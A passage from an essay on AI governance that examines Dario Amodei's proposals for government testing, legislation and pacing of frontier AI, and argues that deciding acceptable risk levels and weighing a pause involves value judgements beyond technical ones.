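The leaders of frontier companies have increasingly said they should not decide alone. In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory testing and government power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In September he proposed that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the idea of slowing down, but Stokel-Walker reports they did not help work out the details.

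Amodei's November essay is more specific, proposing legislation based on five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier. Public consultation is not among them. The public's role is to elect legislators and read the risk analyses that companies publish, which Amodei says improves society's oversight.

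He also objects to the usual question of whether the benefits of AI are worth its risks, because that framing implies the odds of disaster are fixed. In his view, developers can change those odds by building carefully. He is right, and this is a good reason to put most of the effort into safety. But he accepts that the risk will never be zero and writes that the right choices can make it "very small". Someone still has to decide how small it must be. By the squared rule above, for example, a yearly chance of one in a million would be twice the limit for a disaster that killed 1,000 people.

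The same issue arises with Amodei's rejection of a pause. He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and it is possible to build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The third reason is largely a technical judgement, but the first two require weighing one danger against another and both against the benefits. People who accept all of Amodei's facts could weigh them differently.
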